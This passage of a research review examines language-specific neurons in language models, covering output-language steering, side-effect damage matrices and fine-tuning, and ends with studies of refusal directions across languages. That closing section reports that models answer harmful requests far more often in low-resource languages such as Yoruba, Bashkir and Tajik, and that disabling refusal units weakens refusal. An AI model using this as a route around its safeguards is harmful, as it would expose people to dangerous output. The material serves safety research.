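It also multiplies the neurons of the question's language by zero. The table compares this with two alternatives, using the 5% of neurons with the lowest LAPE scores. Success means that fastText recognized the target language.

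| Change to the target language's neurons | Alone | With the question's language silenced |
|---|---|---|
| Add the average on the target language | 43.3% | 55.4% |
| Add that average minus the average on the other 20 languages | 37.5% | 51.2% |
| Replace the value with the average on the target language | 32.8% | 42.8% |

Silencing the neurons for the question's language helps with every method, and addition works better than replacement. The paper suggests that addition disrupts the model less because it preserves the variation in each neuron's activity. But addition could also work better because it produces a higher value than replacement whenever the neuron is already positive. If a neuron has a value of 0.3 and its average on Japanese is 1.1, addition sets it to 1.4 and replacement to 1.1. Repeating the comparison with both methods scaled to the same average value would distinguish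 between the two explanations.

Even the best method fails almost half the time, so the paper's claim that such interventions "reliably" steer the model is too strong. It was relatively easy to force the model to output Chinese, Korean, Japanese and German, but harder for languages with less training data.

In some of the successful answers, the content also changed with the language. Asked in Russian where it was from, the model replied in German that it came from Germany. Asked in French for its name, it gave a Korean name in Korean. A model that has begun a sentence in Korean is more likely to give a Korean name anyway, so these answers don't show that the neurons encode nationality.

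In another experiment, *Language Arithmetics* switched off the neurons for one language after another while Llama-3.1-8B answered 70 English questions. Without its English neurons, the model answered in Spanish, French or Russian in a few cases. When its French neurons were also off, most of the changed answers were in Russian. After several more languages were switched off, it answered in Thai, Vietnamese and Chinese. The paper calls these "fallback" languages and interprets the sequence as the model's internal order of preference. However, the sequence also depends on the order in which the researchers switched languages off. Thai and Vietnamese may have appeared late simply because they were not among the 21 languages, so their neurons were never switched off.

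### A score that counts near misses

*Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* reports a much higher success rate, over 90% on average, though with a different measure. The experiments amplified LAPE neurons in small versions of Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and SeaLLMs-v3, a model for Southeast Asian languages. Replacing each neuron's value with its maximum or median over sentences in the target language worked best.

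The test sentences state facts and end in an answer that differs between languages, such as the English or Chinese name for Ireland. For each sentence, let

δ = log p(answer in the target language) − log p(answer in the original language)

The Language Steering Shift (LSS) score is the share of sentences for which the intervention raises δ. For Indonesian sentences, setting neurons to their maximum gave an average LSS of 96% to 99% across 14 target languages, depending on the model.

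LSS counts any increase as a success, however small. Suppose a model gives the English answer a probability of 0.60 and the Chinese one 0.001, and the intervention changes these to 0.59 and 0.002. LSS counts this as a success, although the English answer is still almost 300 times as likely. An intervention that moved δ at random would score about 50%, so the scores for steering from Indonesian to Malay, which were mostly between 48% and 57%, show no effect. The paper attributes these scores to the similarity of the two languages.

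LSS can also be high for interventions that should have the opposite effect. Setting the English neurons to zero, which was meant to deactivate them, scored 84% to 100% for steering from Indonesian *towards* English. This may be because these neurons have slightly negative activations on Indonesian text, so setting them to zero slightly increases their activation.

A model can have a high LSS without actually switching languages when it generates text. In Gemma 2 2B, LSS from Indonesian to Russian was 100%. But when the model had to translate from English with a prompt that didn't name the target language, amplifying the Russian neurons left translation quality at almost zero. The model could translate into Russian when the prompt named it.

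### Replies in the wrong language

Steering could help stop models from answering in a language the user didn't ask for. Tang and colleagues tested this on LLaMA-2 70B, which often answered non-English questions in another language. Raising the activations of the target language's neurons to their usual average increased the share of answers in the right language from 70% to 96%, averaged over six languages. Indonesian improved most, from 40% to 99%.

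LLaMA-2 70B is a base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions. In *Can Language Neuron Intervention Reduce Non-Target Language Output?*, Xie, Kim and colleagues (2025) repeated the test under conditions closer to ordinary use. They used three Llama chat models and BLOOMZ, an instruction-trained version of BLOOM, and named the desired language in every prompt. They forced neurons as Kojima and colleagues had done while the models answered questions and summarized news in six languages.

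The improvement nearly disappeared, with Xie and colleagues reporting an average reduction in wrong-language answers of 0.83%. But the 48 results in their table average a reduction of 2.5 percentage points. Most of that comes from two results for Japanese in BLOOMZ, where wrong-language answers fell from 72% to 25% on questions and from 85% to 46% on summaries. The other 46 results average a reduction of 0.8 points.

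Several results got worse after the intervention. The share of summaries in the wrong language rose from 18% to 31% for Chinese in the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model, and from 13% to 34% for Indonesian in BLOOMZ. The smaller Llama-2 chat model barely improved on Japanese, writing none of its summaries in Japanese before the intervention and 2% afterwards.

To find out why, Xie and colleagues looked at next-token probabilities for Japanese summaries in that smaller Llama-2 model. The intervention usually raised the probability of Japanese tokens, but not enough to make one the most probable. They always used the most probable token, so the output stayed the same. These cases would count as successes under LSS. Random sampling would produce Japanese in some of them, but Xie and colleagues note that higher sampling temperatures also make wrong-language replies more common.

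Forcing neurons often changed the meaning of an answer too. On Japanese questions, the intervention made 19% of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers better and 18% worse, and corrected the language of only 10%. Excluding the neurons that English and the target language share didn't help. Xie and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Kelly Marchisio and others, which found that examples in the prompt and fine-tuning on several languages are effective remedies that don't require forcing neurons.

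### Another language or a better answer

When steering improves a score, the model may have become better at the language, or it may only have started using it. BLEU, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a reference, doesn't distinguish between these cases. Even a perfect French translation scores close to zero if the reference is in German.

Comparing prompts that name the target language with prompts that don't shows the difference. The table gives BLEU scores for translation from English. The Llama-2 results come from Kojima and colleagues, and the others from *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*.

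| Model and target language | Not named, unsteered | Not named, steered | Named, unsteered | Named, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, German | 2.6 | 17.7 | 32.8 | 24.4 |
| Llama-2 7B, Japanese | 0.3 | 10.4 | 24.3 | 19.7 |
| SeaLLMs-v3 7B, French | 0.3 | 25.0 | 30.5 | 29.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Italian | 0.3 | 0.5 | 25.3 | 22.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Indonesian | 1.1 | 25.0 | 21.3 | 23.4 |

In the first three rows, steering gives a large gain when the prompt doesn't name the output language, but the model does better still when it is told which language to use. When the prompt already names the language, steering makes the translation worse. Llama-2 wrote German in 99% of those steered outputs, so the eight-point loss comes from the quality of the translation. The neurons here seem to switch on an ability the model already had.

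Indonesian in Qwen2.5 is the exception, because steering helps even when the prompt names the language. Steering may make the model better at Indonesian, but BLEU would also rise if steering only corrected cases where the model answered in the wrong language. Scoring only the sentences that come out in Indonesian both with and without steering would distinguish these explanations.

Forcing neurons cannot give a model an ability it lacks. BLOOM's official training data contains no German or Japanese, although Kojima and colleagues suspect that a little of both slipped in. Forcing neurons made it write German in 86% of free passages, but its German translations stayed at a BLEU score of 1.3. Steering greatly reduced BLOOMZ's wrong-language answers to Japanese questions, but its ROUGE-L score, which measures overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1, rose only from 0.02 to 0.05.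 Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.14 on the same questions without steering.

Steering improved answer quality only slightly, although Tang and colleagues call the improvement remarkable. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10, and the average rose from 3.79 to 3.95. Switching off random neurons changed the grade for a language by up to 0.26, and only Spanish clearly gained more than that from steering (+0.51). The grade for Indonesian rose only from 4.16 to 4.28, even though the share of answers in Indonesian more than doubled. The language of the answer therefore seems to have had little effect on GPT-4's grades.

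### Why leaving English is harder

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* also tested whether the English neurons that LAPE misses, whose activations are negative on English text, steer Llama-3.1-8B differently from those with positive activations.

The experiment used 400 text samples in each of seven languages. To switch from English to French, for example, it set the English neurons to their average activation on the other languages and the French neurons to their average activation on French. To switch from French to English, it did the reverse. The table gives the share of outputs in the intended language, averaged over six languages paired with English.

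| English neurons changed | Away from English | Towards English |
|---|---|---|
| LAPE's 61 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| The 68 with a positive average on English | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| All those with a negative average on English | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| The top 68 of those with a negative average | 0.76 | 0.43 |

Changing the positive neurons can switch the output to English but rarely away from it. Their average success rate of 0.15 for switching away from English comes entirely from Japanese (0.49) and Chinese (0.39), and the rate was zero for French, Spanish, Vietnamese and Indonesian. Changing the negative neurons works in about three quarters of cases. The number of neurons doesn't explain the difference, because a negative set the same size as the positive one works just as well.

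A plausible explanation is that the model writes English by default. Setting the positive neurons to their non-English average removes a signal for English but leaves that default in place, while doing the same to the negative neurons activates a signal that the text is not English. This would also explain why silencing LAPE's English neurons in *Language Arithmetics* moved only a few answers into other languages.

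The two groups' effects are not fully separate, since the negative neurons also switch many outputs to English. The 0.96 for the positive neurons is also weaker evidence of their effect than it seems, because according to the paper, models often reply in English to non-English input anyway, and the table doesn't include the rate for an unmodified model.

In a related test, switching off LAPE's English neurons and activating those of another language changed the output from English to the intended language in 0% of cases in SmolLM3-3B, 0.5% in Llama-3.1-8B and 37% in Qwen3-4B. With the distribution-aware neurons, including those that several languages share, the rates were 60%, 87% and 95%. In Llama-3.1-8B, switching from English to Chinese never worked with only the neurons assigned to a single language, but worked in 89% of cases when the shared neurons were added.

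These failures are consistent with the 55% success rate in *Language Arithmetics*, because only one of its 21 starting languages was English. Kojima and colleagues did switch Llama-2's output from English to other languages without targeting its English neurons, but their prompt asked for a translation, so English was no longer the obvious language to continue in.

### When the model settles on a language

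Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, studied where the English default arises in Gemma-3-4B, a base model with 34 layers. They paired two translation prompts for the same sentence, one that the model handles badly, such as Kashmiri to Chinese, and one that it handles well, such as Hindi to English. They then copied the residual stream at the last token of the good prompt into the bad one, one layer at a time and only for the first generated token.

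If the output improves, the copied state could have supplied the content of the sentence, the choice of language or both. Four versions of the donor state help to separate them:

- The *matched* donor comes from the same sentence.
- The *shuffled* donor comes from a different sentence, so it has the right output language but the wrong content.
- The *mean* donor is the average state over all the good prompts, rescaled to normal length.
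- The *mean-difference* donor leaves the original state in place and adds the average difference between good and bad prompts.

When the good prompt asked for English, copying had almost no effect before layer 15. Between layers 15 and 16, all four donors began to switch the output to English. The matched donor raised the output's similarity to the English reference by 8.0 points at layer 15 and 28.5 at layer 16, and the shuffled donor raised it by 7.8 and 28.5. Which sentence was used made no difference, so the state at this point carries a signal for English that is independent of content. Adding one fixed direction was enough to reproduce the switch, with 68% to 94% of outputs in English, depending on the language pair.

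Content arrived one layer later. When both prompts in a pair asked for the same target language, the matched donor's advantage over the shuffled one grew from 0.4 points at layer 16 to 4.4 at layer 17. Accuracy on a reading comprehension test also rose with the matched donor, from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17, but never exceeded chance with the shuffled donor.

For most targets other than English, the language changed only when Qian and Scherrer copied the state at layers 22 to 24. They found the same order in two other models:

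| Layer at which each signal appears | Gemma-3-4B (34 layers) | Qwen3.5-9B (32 layers) | Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Content | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Final target language | 24 | 28 | 24 |

The first two stages have strong support, although in Llama the switch to English builds up gradually over layers 10 to 13. The third stage has less support. Copying the state for Swedish into a prompt for Nynorsk, a written form of Norwegian, changed the output language in at most 12% of cases, and copying the state for Russian into a prompt for Ukrainian changed it in at most 8%. Even copying the state for Chinese into a prompt for Khmer changed it in only 44% of cases at most. The logit lens gives independent support, since the probability of Cyrillic letters in translations into Russian stays at or below 0.10 until layer 23 and then rises to 0.38 at layer 24.

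The name "English default" may also be too narrow. Qian and Scherrer found that other well-resourced languages in the Latin script behave like English, with a switch at layers 15 to 17. This would reconcile their results with those of Dumas and colleagues, who changed Llama 2's output to Italian by copying its state at layers 12 to 16. In translations from English into Nynorsk, the logit lens shows common English words peaking at layer 22 and then fading, but the model could be repeating the English source sentence.

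Qian and Scherrer intervened on the residual stream, so any conclusion about neurons from their results is an inference. In Llama-3.1-8B, at least two thirds of the language-selective neurons are in the last eight layers, which begin at about the point where the final language emerges. Most of these neurons therefore act too late to create the English default, but they can still influence which language replaces it. This is consistent with the cases Xie and colleagues found where the target language became more probable, but not enough to become the output language. It also fits a layer-by-layer test in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, where amplification in Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, had the most effect at layer 19 and the least at layer 10.

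The order of the stages also suggests how to change the output language with less damage to meaning. Kojima and colleagues' lists, which Xie and colleagues' method reproduces, include many neurons in the first few layers, before the content has reached the last token. Forcing only the late neurons should disturb the content less. The negative neurons are the best candidates for switching the output away from English, and patching them one layer at a time would show whether they prevent the English default from forming or override it later.

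## Damage to other languages and general ability

Removing a model's French neurons should make it worse at French and leave everything else alone. Researchers check this with a damage matrix. They remove the neurons of language i, measure the loss on language j, and record the change:

D(i, j) = loss on j without the neurons of i − loss on j with them

The diagonal entries, where i and j are the same language, measure the intended damage, and the other entries measure the side effects. Selectivity is the average diagonal entry divided by the average of the other entries.

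### Perplexity and whole answers

In 2024, Tang and colleagues reported that disabling LAPE neurons had "negligible effects" on the perplexity of other languages, but they found much larger side effects when they tested generated text. They asked LLaMA-2 70B open-ended questions in six languages, disabled one language's neurons at a time, and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 10. Disabling the French neurons lowered the rating of French answers from 4.19 to 2.50 and that of Spanish answers from 3.51 to 2.29. The table gives the drop in rating for every combination.

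| Neurons disabled | Chinese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Indonesian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.84 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| French | 0.61 | 1.69 | 1.22 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| Spanish | 0.79 | 1.62 | 1.50 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| Vietnamese | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| Indonesian | 0.63 | 1.09 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 1.32 | 0.06 |
| Japanese | 1.09 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 1.02 |

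Every entry is a loss. Target languages lost 1.39 points on average and the other languages 0.63, so selectivity is only 2.2. Of the 30 side effects, 25 are larger than the 0.26 points that disabling random neurons can account for. In three of the six rows, another language lost more points than the target did. Shared neurons can explain why French lost points along with Spanish, and Chinese along with Japanese. They less obviously explain the Vietnamese row, where French and Spanish lost slightly more than Vietnamese.

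The contrast with perplexity may be partly due to the model used, because the main perplexity comparison was on LLaMA-2 7B. When Tang and colleagues disabled more and more French neurons in the 70B version, Spanish perplexity rose too.

Perplexity differences also make damage look larger in languages where perplexity was already high. A rise from 5 to 6 and one from 50 to 60 are the same increase in negative log-likelihood (0.18), but the second looks ten times as large in a matrix of perplexity differences. In the Hindi result from Verma and colleagues, for example, perplexity rose by a factor of about 2.8, which is a difference of more than 1,900. One entry that large can make real side effects in other languages look negligible.

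Errors also accumulate in generated text. Suppose a damaged model produces a stray foreign word at 1% of tokens. Its perplexity on a fixed text would rise by only about 1%, because it predicts each token from the correct preceding text. But a 300-token answer would have about a 95% chance of containing at least one stray word, and the model would base the rest of the answer on text that includes the error.

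For example, Tang and colleagues disabled the neurons for Simplified Chinese and asked the model to describe reaching the summit of Mount Everest. It replied in Traditional characters, added a sentence in English and wrote two syllables of the mountain's Chinese name in Latin letters. It still described an excited climber on the summit, so the damage was mostly to the writing, not the content.

### Reading comprehension and school mathematics

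*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* measured damage on two tasks. Belebele tests reading comprehension with 900 four-option questions per language. MGSM has 250 school maths problems per language, and the model must write out its reasoning after seeing eight worked examples in the same language. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell after mean-patching in the target language (before the slash) and in the other languages (after it). A negative number means accuracy rose.

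| Model and test | LAPE | Three-way score | Distribution-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Belebele | 2.75 / 0.07 | 1.22 / −0.02 | 4.94 / −0.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MGSM | 6.96 / 0.88 | 4.40 / 0.30 | 9.44 / 0.18 |
| SmolLM3-3B, Belebele | 2.46 / 0.14 | 1.25 / 0.01 | 5.56 / 0.15 |
| SmolLM3-3B, MGSM | 3.60 / 0.06 | 0.72 / −0.64 | 7.76 / −0.40 |

The losses of 5 to 9 points are small compared with the damage to text prediction. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same intervention raised the target language's negative log-likelihood by 1.2 on average, which more than triples perplexity, but the model kept more than three quarters of its Belebele margin over the 25% accuracy expected from guessing. The scoring may explain part of this difference. Belebele scoring compares the probabilities of four answers in the same language, so damage that makes all four less likely by a similar amount cancels out.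 This doesn't happen on MGSM, where the model has to generate text to reach the answer.

The average side effects are near zero because gains and losses largely cancel. Of 5,000 MGSM answers in other languages, patching one language's distribution-aware neurons in Llama-3.1-8B made 124 correct answers wrong and 115 wrong answers correct. Patching LAPE's neurons made 297 correct answers wrong and 253 wrong answers correct. About 5% of answers changed in the first case and 11% in the second, although average accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in both.

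The distribution-aware figures also cover only neurons assigned to a single language. Llama-3.1-8B has 27 such neurons for Chinese, and patching them lowered scores by 0.1 points on Belebele and did not lower them on MGSM. Patching LAPE's 715 Chinese neurons lowered scores by 3.3 and 8.0 points. The task experiments left out the neurons that Chinese shares with Japanese. In Aya-23-8B, adding shared neurons to the Chinese set increased the rise in Chinese negative log-likelihood from 0.25 to 2.36, but it also worsened the model's Japanese. The method's clean matrix is therefore partly a result of excluding shared neurons from the single-language lists.

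### Distance, replacement value and number of neurons

Mean-patching moves each selected neuron 1.6 to 2.2 standard deviations from its usual value in the target language. Moving random neurons equally far does only about 1% as much damage. This displacement-matched control uses the same number of neurons in each layer, all from outside the selected sets.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the selected neurons raised negative log-likelihood by 1.198 in the target language and by 0.006 in the others. The random neurons raised it by 0.013 in both cases, so they did more damage to the other languages than the selected neurons did. In SmolLM3-3B, the random neurons raised it by 0.010, compared with 1.395 for the selected neurons.

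This rules out distance in standard deviations as the explanation, but the selected and random neurons may still differ in other ways. A neuron's effect on the residual stream also depends on its output weights and on how widely its activation varies. The selected neurons also all move towards values that are normal in other languages, while random neurons move in no meaningful common direction. A stricter control would patch neurons that distinguish topics, such as sport and law, and match the size of the change in the residual stream.

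The replacement value can change the result tenfold, and not only for English. Setting the 616 Spanish neurons in Llama-3.1-8B to zero raised the negative log-likelihood of Spanish by 0.17, while mean-patching them raised it by 1.84. This gap is surprising because the neurons' average activation on other languages is −0.01, almost zero. However, about 2% of them, roughly a dozen, have a negative average on Spanish, and mean-patching probably switches these on. LAPE selects only neurons that are often positive in the target language, and the two interventions have almost the same effect on its Spanish neurons (0.07 and 0.08). A few neurons that signal "not Spanish" may therefore cause most of the damage, and patching those dozen alone would test this.

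Enlarging the set of neurons increases side effects faster than damage to the target language. In SmolLM3-3B, loosening the distribution-aware cutoff from 1.5% to 5% raised the number of neurons from 3,885 to 12,444 and cut selectivity from 146 to 69. Some of that decline comes from newly included groups of neurons tied to three languages, which have weak effects. Among single-language neurons, average damage to the target language rose only from 1.47 to 1.64, and damage to other languages stayed below 0.02. With equally large sets, LAPE's selectivity fell from 10 to 8.

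### Inference, code and reasoning

Damage to text prediction can also look harmless on one task and serious on another. Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, trained models on tasks in English and tested them in other languages while replacing the activations of the test language's neurons. In XNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In XQuAD, it answers a question with a phrase from a passage. The table gives accuracy on XNLI and the percentage of exactly matching answers on XQuAD for Llama 3.1 8B, with neurons identified by LAPE.

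| Test and language | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to the language's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI, Vietnamese | 80.5 | 79.8 | 79.5 |
| XNLI, Hindi | 75.0 | 74.4 | 75.2 |
| XNLI, Urdu | 70.0 | 68.5 | 70.4 |
| XQuAD, Vietnamese | 41 | 32 | 40 |
| XQuAD, Hindi | 38 | 23 | 40 |
| XQuAD, Chinese | 56 | 33 | 10 |

Mondal and colleagues conclude that setting neurons to zero raises perplexity without significantly harming task performance. This holds for XNLI, where the model only has to choose among three labels, but XQuAD scores fell by 9 to 23 points. In Llama, however, XQuAD scores changed by at most a point when they zeroed neurons selected with a second method, which does not compare languages.

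The measured damage also depends on the metric. Setting the Chinese neurons to their average value cut exact matches from 56% to 10%, but F1, which gives credit for partly correct phrases, fell only from 77.5 to 62.8. The model often found roughly the right part of the passage but no longer picked out the exact phrase.

The closest evidence on code comes from neurons for programming languages. Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, used LAPE to identify neurons specific to each of five programming languages in Llama-3.1-8B, counting attention outputs as neurons too. They disabled each language's neurons and measured how often at least one of three attempted programs passed all its tests. Disabling the Python neurons lowered the success rate from 46% to 43% in Python, but from 41% to 26% in JavaScript. Disabling the Java neurons slightly raised the success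 rate in Java. Yin and colleagues suggest that programming languages share too many constructs, such as loops, for entropy to separate them.

Disabling the 14,304 neurons classed as language-agnostic, about 1% of the total, reduced every score to zero. The model may have lost its ability to program or its ability to write anything coherent, and a test on ordinary text would distinguish these. None of these studies removed the neurons for a human language, such as French, and then tested the model on code or on recalling facts in another language.

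The evidence for reasoning is better, although it concerns language processing as a whole rather than single languages. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, studied 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They built pairs of nearly identical prompts with different correct answers, such as "the key" (is) and "the keys" (are), and estimated how much each neuron contributed to the choice between answers. They then replaced the activations of the 0.1% of neurons that contributed most to one language task with those from the other prompt in the pair.

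This lowered accuracy by 20.4% on average on other language tasks, but by less than 0.5% on formal, physical and social reasoning. Zeroing and mean-patching gave similar results. The damaged models made grammatical mistakes while their reasoning stayed mostly intact, much like LLaMA-2's Everest answer. The separation was weaker in the other direction. Ablating the neurons for physical reasoning lowered accuracy by 16.0% on other physical tasks and by 4.1% on tasks in the other domains.

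### Attempts to make a model better

If removing a language's neurons harms a model's performance in that language, strengthening them might improve it. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* tested this with LAPE neurons in six models, setting each neuron to its maximum activation over sentences in the corresponding language. The table gives the range of the six models' average changes in accuracy, in percentage points. Include-lite tests regional knowledge, XWinograd tests identifying what a pronoun refers to, and XCOPA tests reasoning about cause and effect.

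| Test | Neurons of the test language | Neurons of another language |
|---|---|---|
| Include-lite | +0.2 to +1.0 | −1.0 to +0.5 |
| XWinograd | −0.8 to +1.3 | −7.2 to −3.4 |
| XCOPA | −0.4 to +0.1 | −6.0 to −1.4 |

Amplifying a language's neurons changes little for that language and harms the others, which reverses the usual pattern in the damage matrix. This makes sense, because French neurons are already active on French text, while forcing them on during a Japanese question adds a misleading signal. Some individual languages gained up to 10%, but with so many changes measured, the largest is bound to look impressive, and the average changes are close to zero.

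Mondal and colleagues tested whether activating the target language's neurons would help a model apply what it had learned in English. On XNLI, no replacement value improved accuracy by even one point. A few gains on XQuAD were larger, but they were inconsistent. With the second selection method, setting the neurons to their average value raised the Chinese score from 56% to 61% and lowered the Hindi score from 38% to 34%.

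They also fine-tuned the neurons, again without success. XNLI accuracy was 80.1% after training the Vietnamese neurons in Llama 3.1, compared with 80.5% without neuron tuning, and training random neurons gave similar results. However, neuron tuning had little chance of helping in this experiment. The training examples were in English, on which neurons selected for Vietnamese are mostly inactive, and the attention layers were trained in every condition and could learn the task without neuron tuning.

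Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models*, instead trained on text in the target language. For each of 12 languages, including Maltese, Welsh and Nepali, they trained only the weights of that language's LAPE neurons, on up to 100 million tokens. The table shows average scores for Llama-3.1-8B. LoRA adds small trainable matrices to a model, and IA³ rescales its activations by learned factors.

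| What was trained | All target-language tests | Translation into the language | Reading comprehension | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.6 | 11.6 | 66.5 | 63.1 |
| Language neurons | 33.0 | 16.6 | 66.8 | 63.0 |
| Random neurons | 29.9 | 15.8 | 59.8 | 58.8 |
| LoRA | 28.4 | 15.6 | 56.6 | 56.1 |
| IA³ | 30.1 | 12.0 | 64.3 | 63.2 |
| Whole model | 11.9 | 9.3 | 21.2 | 25.5 |

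Training the language neurons improved translation into the target language without damaging reading comprehension or general knowledge. Training random neurons achieved about 85% of that gain but damaged both abilities, so the main advantage of training the language neurons is avoiding this damage.

The neurons' location could account for that, because most of the language neurons are in the upper layers, whereas Gurgurov and colleagues spread the random ones evenly over the network. Random neurons with the same distribution over layers would be a fairer comparison. The whole-model result is also a weak baseline, because that model scored below chance on reading comprehension, which suggests that the training broke it. Results also varied by language, from a gain of 21.5 points for Maltese in Aya-Expanse-8B to a loss of 2.4 for Slovenian in Mistral-Nemo-12B.

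Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Less Language is More*, took the opposite approach and removed language-specific information to improve reasoning. They worked on the residual stream and not on neurons. For each language, they averaged the model's state at the last token of many prompts, and from the differences between these averages they computed a small subspace that distinguishes the languages. They then subtracted part of each state h:

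h′ = h − λ · (the part of h that lies in the language subspace)

where λ sets the strength. They did this in the middle layers and restored the language information in higher ones, so that the model could still answer in the right language.

Average accuracy rose in all ten models on all three tests, by 0.5 to 3.5 points on MGSM, 1.0 to 5.9 on XWinograd and 0.5 to 4.0 on a multilingual knowledge test. Gains this consistent are unlikely to be due to chance. Gains for single languages are less reliable. For example, the unmodified Qwen2.5-3B scored 59.6% on Japanese maths problems in one comparison and 56.0% in another.

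The gains may not come from separating language from reasoning. Zhao and colleagues found that the intervention hardly changed English representations, yet English maths accuracy in one model rose from 79.2% to 84.8%. The main experiments also lack a comparison with removing a random subspace of the same size, which would show whether the language directions matter.

These gains seem to conflict with the nine-point loss on MGSM after mean-patching language neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. The location of those neurons may explain the difference, since about 80% of them are in the last eight layers. Zhao and colleagues also found that removing language information from the upper layers sharply reduced the model's ability to reason and answer in the right language. A model may therefore need language-specific signals to write out a solution but not to work it out. Patching only the language neurons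 in the middle layers and repeating MGSM would test this.

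## Safety and refusal units across languages

A model that refuses a harmful request in English may answer the same request in Korean or Yoruba. One possible reason is that refusal depends on different units in each language, and safety training, which is mostly in English, never developed some of them. Another is that all languages share the same units, but requests in some languages activate them too weakly. Researchers have studied residual stream directions, neurons and sparse autoencoder features to find the reason, and have reached three different conclusions. Disabling the units a study links to refusal generally weakens refusal, often in several languages at once.

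### One direction for 14 languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, argue for a single shared mechanism. They translated harmful and harmless English requests into 13 other languages and recorded the residual stream near the end of each prompt. For each language, they then computed a refusal direction:

r = (average state on harmful requests) − (average state on harmless requests)

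They first dropped the harmful requests that the model seemed unlikely to refuse, so the direction should reflect refusal and not only harmful content. In the instruction-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the directions for different languages were nearly parallel. In Llama, the directions were most similar around layer 12 of 32.

The direction also affects the models' behavior. Adding a multiple of the English r to the residual stream at one layer reduced Gemma's compliance (the share of harmful requests it doesn't refuse) to 0% in most languages. The exception was Yoruba, where it fell only from 58% to 28%. Directions from German and Thai worked about as well as the English one.

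If languages share the direction, something else must explain why models refuse unevenly across languages. Wang and colleagues suggest that models separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English. They measured this separation with the silhouette score, which compares each request's distance to its own group with its distance to the other group. The score is near 0 when the groups overlap and near 1 when they are far apart.

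| Language | Llama, compliance | Llama, silhouette | Gemma, compliance | Gemma, silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 0.50 | 0.4% | 0.31 |
| German | 3.5% | 0.22 | 1.4% | 0.29 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 0.24 | 4.5% | 0.28 |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 0.23 | 3.1% | 0.28 |
| Korean | 29.2% | 0.25 | 7.9% | 0.29 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.32 | 56.6% | 0.23 |

English has the clearest separation, but in the other languages the separation score is a poor guide to how often Llama complies with harmful requests. Llama complies eight times as often in Korean as in German, although Korean has the higher score, and Yoruba scores higher than both. Script isn't an obvious explanation either, since Llama complies with 3.8% of harmful requests in Russian, which uses Cyrillic, and 9.1% in Polish, which uses the Latin alphabet.

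A second result supports the explanation better. In the models' internal states, the harmful requests that they answered lie between the refused requests and the harmless ones. When Wang and colleagues shifted the states for these answered requests towards those for refused ones, the models refused 75% to 100% of them, depending on the model and language. So a request's position relative to the refused ones seems to matter more than how well the two groups separate overall.

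### Languages in which models rarely refuse

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that study. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the experiments on Qwen2.5-14B with Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language spoken in Russia) and Tajik.

| Language | Compliance | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.36 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.17 |
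| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.09 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.05 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.07 |

Here the silhouette score does track compliance. Belarusian behaves much like English. Its refusal direction is nearly parallel to the English one, and adding the English direction cut compliance to 1%. The effect was weaker but still large in Bashkir and Tajik, where the model otherwise hardly ever refuses. Adding the English direction removed about half of the harmful answers in these languages, cutting compliance to 41% and 43%.

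The reverse effect is weaker. Ivanova measures each direction's effect on refusal as a percentage of the largest change still possible. The direction derived from Tajik had an effect of 63% on Belarusian and 30% on English, while the one derived from Bashkir had effects of 25% and 1%. Ivanova concludes that neither direction reliably influences refusal in any language, but this is too strong for Tajik.

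A refusal direction computed from Bashkir may be poor because the model refuses too few Bashkir requests to average over. The choice of layer could also matter. Ivanova took the English direction from layer 30, where the Bashkir direction is almost perpendicular to it, but the two languages' directions are more similar around layers 35 to 40. The Tajik and English directions are most similar around layers 20 to 25. Taking each language's direction from its own best layer would show whether Bashkir and Tajik lack a usable direction or have one at a different layer.

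The compliance figures also need some caution because they include every answer that isn't a refusal. In Belarusian, the model complied with 24% of harmful requests, but only 16% of its answers were harmful. A model that misunderstands a Bashkir request and writes something irrelevant would count as compliant. Ivanova drew on knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi to check the machine translations, and was least confident about the Bashkir ones.

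### Safety neurons anchored in English

In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for individual components instead of a direction. Their "neurons" are rows of the attention query, key and value matrices and columns of the attention output matrix, so none are in the feed-forward block.

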